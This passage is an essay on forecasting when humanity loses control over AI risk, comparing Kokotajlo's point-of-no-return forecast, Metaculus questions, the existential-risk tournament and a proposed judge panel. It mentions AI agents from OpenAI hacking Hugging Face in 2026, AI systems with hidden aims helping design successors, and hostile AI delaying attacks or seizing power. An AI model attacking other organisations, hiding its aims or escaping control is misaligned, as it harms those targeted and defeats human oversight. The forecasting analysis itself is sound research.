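In April 2022 Kokotajlo told Karnofsky that he had no good metrics for forecasting a point of no return but was working on the problem. Without a metric, somebody has to judge whether the point was passed. Kokotajlo knows best what he meant, but he would be judging his own forecast. The "we" in his definition are the people trying to reduce AI risk, who are best placed to say what they can still do. They would have to compare that with what they could do in January 2022, and people are bad at remembering how much influence they once had.

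The better answer seems to be "no". No government had held a summit on AI safety by January 2022, but several have since. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after their own systems attacked other organisations, and members of both parties in Congress formed an AI safety caucus. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, wrote afterwards that she was not sure there would be another warning shot before it was too late, which suggests she thought it was not too late yet.

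But there is a case for "yes". If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and his colleagues expect, a seven-year research programme that starts now will finish far too late. Someone who thinks only such a programme could have worked might say people lost most of their influence during these five years. An AI system with hidden aims may also already be helping to design its successors. A judge who says "no" in January 2027 may have to change the verdict in 2030.

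Even if everyone agreed on whether the crossing had happened, the result would tell us little about Kokotajlo's skill. He gave it a 20% chance within five years. If another forecaster gave it 2% and it didn't happen, the odds that she is the better forecaster would rise by a factor of only about 1.2 (98% divided by 80%).

### Eight curves from 2020

In September 2020 the research organisation Ought invited users of LessWrong to draw their probability of an existential catastrophe for each year up to 2120. The first eight responses gave an average probability of 19.3% before 2120, with the highest risk in 2040. The average is close to Ord's estimate of one in six, partly because some users started from his number, so the eight forecasts were not independent.

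Ought suggested that people state their definitions but did not specify which day counted as the date of the catastrophe. One user explicitly chose the day when it becomes too late to stop the catastrophe. Another, who was dating the attack itself, thought superintelligence would most likely arrive in the 2030s but gave a higher risk to the 2040s (11%) than to the 2030s (8%), partly because a hostile AI might wait before attacking people. A third used Metaculus forecasts of when an AI catastrophe would occur.

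Averaging such answers can produce a misleading date. Suppose two people agree that it will become too late to prevent extinction in 2038 and that the last human will die in 2046. If one answers 2038 and the other answers 2046, the average is 2042, a year in which neither person expects either event.

One user asked when the catastrophe would have occurred if a leader used AI surveillance and life-extending medicine to rule forever and humanity never left Earth. Another dated it to the moment when longtermist effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can and give great weight to the distant future) could no longer do much to prevent it. The first user doubted that people would agree on this date even in hindsight. People still disagree about when it became too late for a small group of influential people to prevent the First World War.

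The reply was that planners need the date anyway, however vague, because they should look for plans that take effect before it. But the writer conceded that this is in a sense backwards, since whether it is too late depends on whether a workable plan exists. Davis's example of the falling ball illustrates the same point.

A third suggestion was to spread the risk over a period instead of naming a day. The forecaster picks a time when humanity could clearly still flourish and a later time when it clearly could not, then divides the risk evenly among the years between them. If those times are 2030 and 2050 and the total risk is 20%, each year gets one percentage point. This would suit a gradual loss of influence, but forecasters would still have to agree on the two dates.

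One user described a case in which the point of no return seems impossible to date. Civilisation falls into poverty for thousands of years, recovers for a few hundred, and repeats this cycle many times until an accident kills everyone. Defining the point by influence helps, because people regain some influence with each recovery and so pass the point only when they lose their last chance to prevent or survive the accident.

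The user who had relied on Metaculus was forecasting extinction, but agreed with a critic in the thread that AI might destroy humanity's potential without killing anyone. Forecasts based on the number of deaths would miss such a catastrophe.

### Metaculus and the number of survivors

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and see the crowd's combined forecast. Its Ragnarök questions cover catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity, and whether they would kill 95% or more.

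In the results that the LessWrong user relied on in 2020, the crowd gave a 7.3% chance that AI would kill more than 95% of people by 2100. A separate Metaculus question put the chance of extinction from any cause at 2%. The user found the two forecasts hard to reconcile. The first outcome could leave almost 5% of humanity alive, or about 400 million people, which is easily enough to rebuild a civilisation. But for both forecasts to be right, an AI that had killed 95% of people would usually have to spare the rest.

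By October 2025, the crowd gave a 26% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more. The 2020 figures implied a chance of about 77%. Forecasters may have come to expect smaller catastrophes, or different people may have been forecasting.

On the same copy of the site, the median forecast for an AI catastrophe, if one happens this century, is April 2036. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) has a median of February 2046 for the death of the last human. The two forecasts apply to different sets of futures, because the forecasters expect most AI catastrophes to leave many people alive. The gap of almost ten years is therefore not a forecast of the time between catastrophe and extinction. Neither date is an estimate of when people could last have prevented the disaster.

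In late October 2025, a crowd of 142 forecasters gave a 2% chance of "yes" to a newer question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). The correct answer could be "no" even if the point of no return had already passed. For example, if AGI arrived in 2030, people lost their last chance to restrain it in 2032, and the last of them died in 2040, the correct answer in 2035 would be "no".

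On another Metaculus question, 49 forecasters expected an average happiness score of 5.18 five years after AGI. Such a score could reveal a miserable future in which nobody had died, but it would not reveal the early stage of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, when people lose control of the economy while still getting richer.

Extinction questions have the further problem that nobody would be left to score a correct "yes". Many forecasting contests use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If humanity survives, a forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is 20% and says so scores 0.04, while she would have scored a perfect 0 by saying 0%. Saying 0% would give her a bad score only if everyone died, and then no one would calculate it. A forecaster who cares only about her score should therefore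 always answer 0%.

A point of no return is better in this respect, because people may live for years after crossing it and could still score the forecast if they knew they had crossed.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest of these exercises was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Of its 169 participants, 89 were experts on nuclear weapons, biology, AI or existential risk in general. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. Participants first made their own forecasts, then compared reasons in teams and could revise their numbers.

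The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for 2100, from all causes:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts gave a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%.

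The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so they also paid people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. This gives participants an incentive to think hard even about extinction. But it can reward conformity, because somebody with good evidence that the others lack earns nothing extra for using it. The people who were best at predicting the others also gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have been better forecasters in general, or just more conventional.

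Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. One participant later wrote that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and that they would have preferred to argue about a few main disagreements, such as when AGI would become dangerous. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51% compared with 19%).

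The wording of a question can greatly change the answers when the probabilities are low. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave different examples. Wording probably sways experts with settled views less, but nobody has shown how much less. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, warned in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

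The tournament missed the point of no return for a simpler reason: it counted deaths. Some participants thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little to gain by hunting them down. That is a reasonable argument about extinction, but the survivors might still have no say over their future. When readers of the results asked about this, a member of the team guessed that the organisers had chosen deaths because they are easier to define. One reader thought the date of losing control mattered more than the date of the catastrophe, though it was a fuzzier concept.

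### 20% against 0.12%

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

The definition was broader than the tournament's. Besides extinction, it covered the human population falling below 1 million before 2100 and staying there for at least a million years. Josh Rosenberg of the Institute discusses the definition in his forum comments, *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*.

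This definition accounts for permanence, but nobody could use it to settle a bet. If the population fell below 1 million in 2090, a judge would have to wait until the year 1,002,090 to be sure. The definition is still useful for finding out what people believe, but it excludes a world in which ten billion people live forever under a machine government or a dictator, which Bostrom and Ord would both count as an existential catastrophe.

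That omission has become more serious as people's worries have changed. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), Michelle Hutchinson attributes the shift partly to better prospects for alignment, the speed of AI progress and concern about American government. She also suspects sociological causes, so she is unsure how much the shift should change anybody's mind. But if longtermists now worry more about AI disasters that leave people alive, an extinction forecast captures less of what they fear.

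Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, wanted to adopt the crowd's view of existential risk, as he does on most questions, but found that none of the combined forecasts looked reliable. This seems right, and the problem is worse for the point of no return, because there are hardly any forecasts besides Kokotajlo's to combine.

| Forecast | Event and threshold | Who decides | What it misses |
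|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2022: 20% within five years | Loss of most influence over AI risk, with no number for "most" | Nobody named | A way to tell whether it came true |
| LessWrong users, 2020: 19.3% before 2120 | Extinction or loss of humanity's potential | Each user | A shared rule for the date |
| Ragnarök, 2025: 26% if there is an AI catastrophe | Loss of at least 95% of the population | Metaculus | Loss of control with few deaths |
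| Five years after AGI, 2025: 2% | Extinction | Metaculus | Slower extinction, and everything short of it |
| Tournament, 2022: experts 6%, superforecasters 1% | Population below 5,000 by 2100, from any cause | The organisers | Survivors with no say over their future |
| Study of 2024: 20% and 0.12% | Extinction, or under 1 million people for a million years | Nobody could in time | A permanent bad regime with a large population |

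### Writing criteria that other people can apply

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) give the best examples of how to turn a vague fear about AI into a usable question. They asked 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, which events would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 questions with written criteria. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of that risk.

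A question is informative in this sense if the event it asks about is reasonably likely and would change people's minds. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2%. One event would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance. Another has a 20% chance and would raise her estimate to 6%, and if it doesn't happen, her estimate drops to 1%. Learning whether the first event happened would change her estimate by about 0.1 percentage points on average, and learning whether the second happened would change it by 1.6. The second event is therefore much more worth asking about, even though the first is far more frightening.

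McCaslin and colleagues' questions about events before 2030 were, by their own measure, nine times as informative on average as popular questions from forecasting sites. With only eight forecasters, the exact ratio means little. The method was also labor-intensive, since it took more than 20 interviews.

One of their questions comes close to the loss of influence. It counts as a "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing assets belonging to at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. An outsider could check these conditions without a theory of what people might have done differently. Meeting them would be a warning rather than a point of no return, since a country could still restore its citizens' votes.

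Resolving these questions still takes judgement, even with written criteria. Another of them asks whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has sought power in ways such as hacking or taking over key systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI moved to contain them. To settle whether this meets the criteria, somebody would have to decide whether containing the agents counts as disabling them, and whether to include the cost of the training pause that followed.

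Identifying a point of no return requires judgement, because no measurement shows what people could still have achieved. A panel of judges is the obvious solution. The judges should not have to reach a consensus, since months of paid argument in the tournament changed hardly anyone's mind. They should not have to agree on the size of the risk either, because their estimates could differ by a factor of 170 if the panel included both sides of the 2024 study. But each judge can say whether, by her own estimate, people's influence has shrunk since a given date.

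### A model question

The question below is new, and none of the forecasters in this section has endorsed it.

> By 1 March 2032, will the governments of the United States and China have lost most of their ability to prevent an existential catastrophe caused by AI?

- Outcome to prevent: human extinction by 2100, or permanent rule over humanity by AI systems or by a small group that uses them, established by 2100.
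- Group: the two national governments, acting together.
- Means: laws, inspections of AI developers, limits on the sale of computer chips, and the shutdown of data centres on their own territory. War does not count, and neither does any technique that nobody knows how to use on the day of the vote.
- Baseline: on 1 March 2027, each judge estimates the risk if the governments do nothing more, and the risk if they use these means as well as they can. The difference is the governments' influence.
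- Threshold: the judges make the same estimates again in 2032. A judge votes "yes" if the influence is below a fifth of her own 2027 figure, the risk with the governments' best effort is at least half of what it was, and the main reason for the loss is what AI systems can do or what people have used them for.
- Judges: three people who put the risk above 10%, three who put it below 1%, and three whom the first six choose together. The organisers publish their names, and those of substitutes, before anyone makes a forecast.
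- Date: the panel votes on 1 March 2032 and again on 1 March 2034. The answer is "yes" if at least five of the nine judges vote "yes" both times.

Suppose one judge in 2027 puts the risk at 20% if the governments do nothing and 10% if they do their best, so their influence is 10 percentage points. In 2032 she puts the two risks at 25% and 24%. Their influence has dropped to 1 point, less than a fifth of what it was, and the risk that remains if they do their best is well above half of the original 10%. If she blames AI for the loss of influence, she votes "yes". If researchers have instead solved alignment by 2032, her figures might be 0.2% and 0.1%. The governments again have almost no influence, but she votes "no" because there is hardly any risk left to reduce.

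A sceptical judge whose figures in 2027 are 0.12% and 0.10% can use the same rule. His estimate of the governments' influence is 500 times smaller than hers, but he only has to say whether it has fallen by more than four fifths.

The second vote allows for the possibility that influence recovers. If a frightening accident in 2033 leads both governments to act while they still can, a "yes" in 2032 will have been premature.

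Governments suit a first question of this kind because people can test some of their means. If the two governments ordered a few large data centres to switch off for a day as a drill, the judges would learn whether the operators obeyed and how long it took. A student who wants to know when her own work will stop mattering would need to ask about a different group, such as people who work on AI risk outside government and the AI companies, and about different means, such as research and persuasion. The rest of the question could stay the same.

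### How it could still go wrong

The judges may be mistaken about what the governments can do. Suppose the true chance of a crossing is 5%, and the panel reaches the right verdict 90% of the time in a single vote. In 100 such cases there are, on average, 5 crossings, and the panel recognises 4.5 of them. It also wrongly finds a crossing in 9.5 of the other 95 cases. About two thirds of its 14 "yes" verdicts are therefore wrong. A forecaster who knows all this should answer 14%, the chance of a "yes" verdict, though she believes the chance of a crossing is 5%.

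A second vote helps a lot if the mistakes in the two votes are independent. The panel would then vote "yes" twice in about 5 of 100 cases and be right in 4 of them. But the same nine people are likely to repeat their mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The choice of judges also affects the result. A sceptic who thinks in 2027 that governments have no influence over the risk cannot later find that this influence has fallen to a fifth of what it was, so will always vote "no". If three of the nine judges are sceptics of this kind, a "yes" needs five of the other six votes. Leaving sceptics out would make a "yes" easier to reach but would give half of the readers a reason to ignore the result.

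The judges could also lose their independence along with everyone else. Alfour worries about a society so dependent on AI that nobody in it has an independent will to govern. The judges there might get their facts from the same AI systems as the officials they are assessing, and report that all is well. The panel would then be least reliable in the case the question is meant to detect. It would help if the judges wrote down in 2027 what evidence would make them vote "yes", so that readers could check later votes against it.

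If an AI takeover or a nuclear war prevents the panel from meeting, there is no good rule for settling the question. Counting a missed vote as "yes" would record a nuclear war unrelated to AI as an AI-induced point of no return. Cancelling the question would bring back the scoring problem of extinction forecasts, since forecasters could ignore the worst futures without hurting their scores.

A "yes" would also come too late to be of much use, because it could not be final before March 2034, and by then the governments would have had little influence for at least two years. Planners could use the forecasts that people make in 2027 and 2028. The later verdict mainly gives forecasters a reason to take the question seriously. If many of them expected a "yes", the governments might act early enough to prove them wrong.
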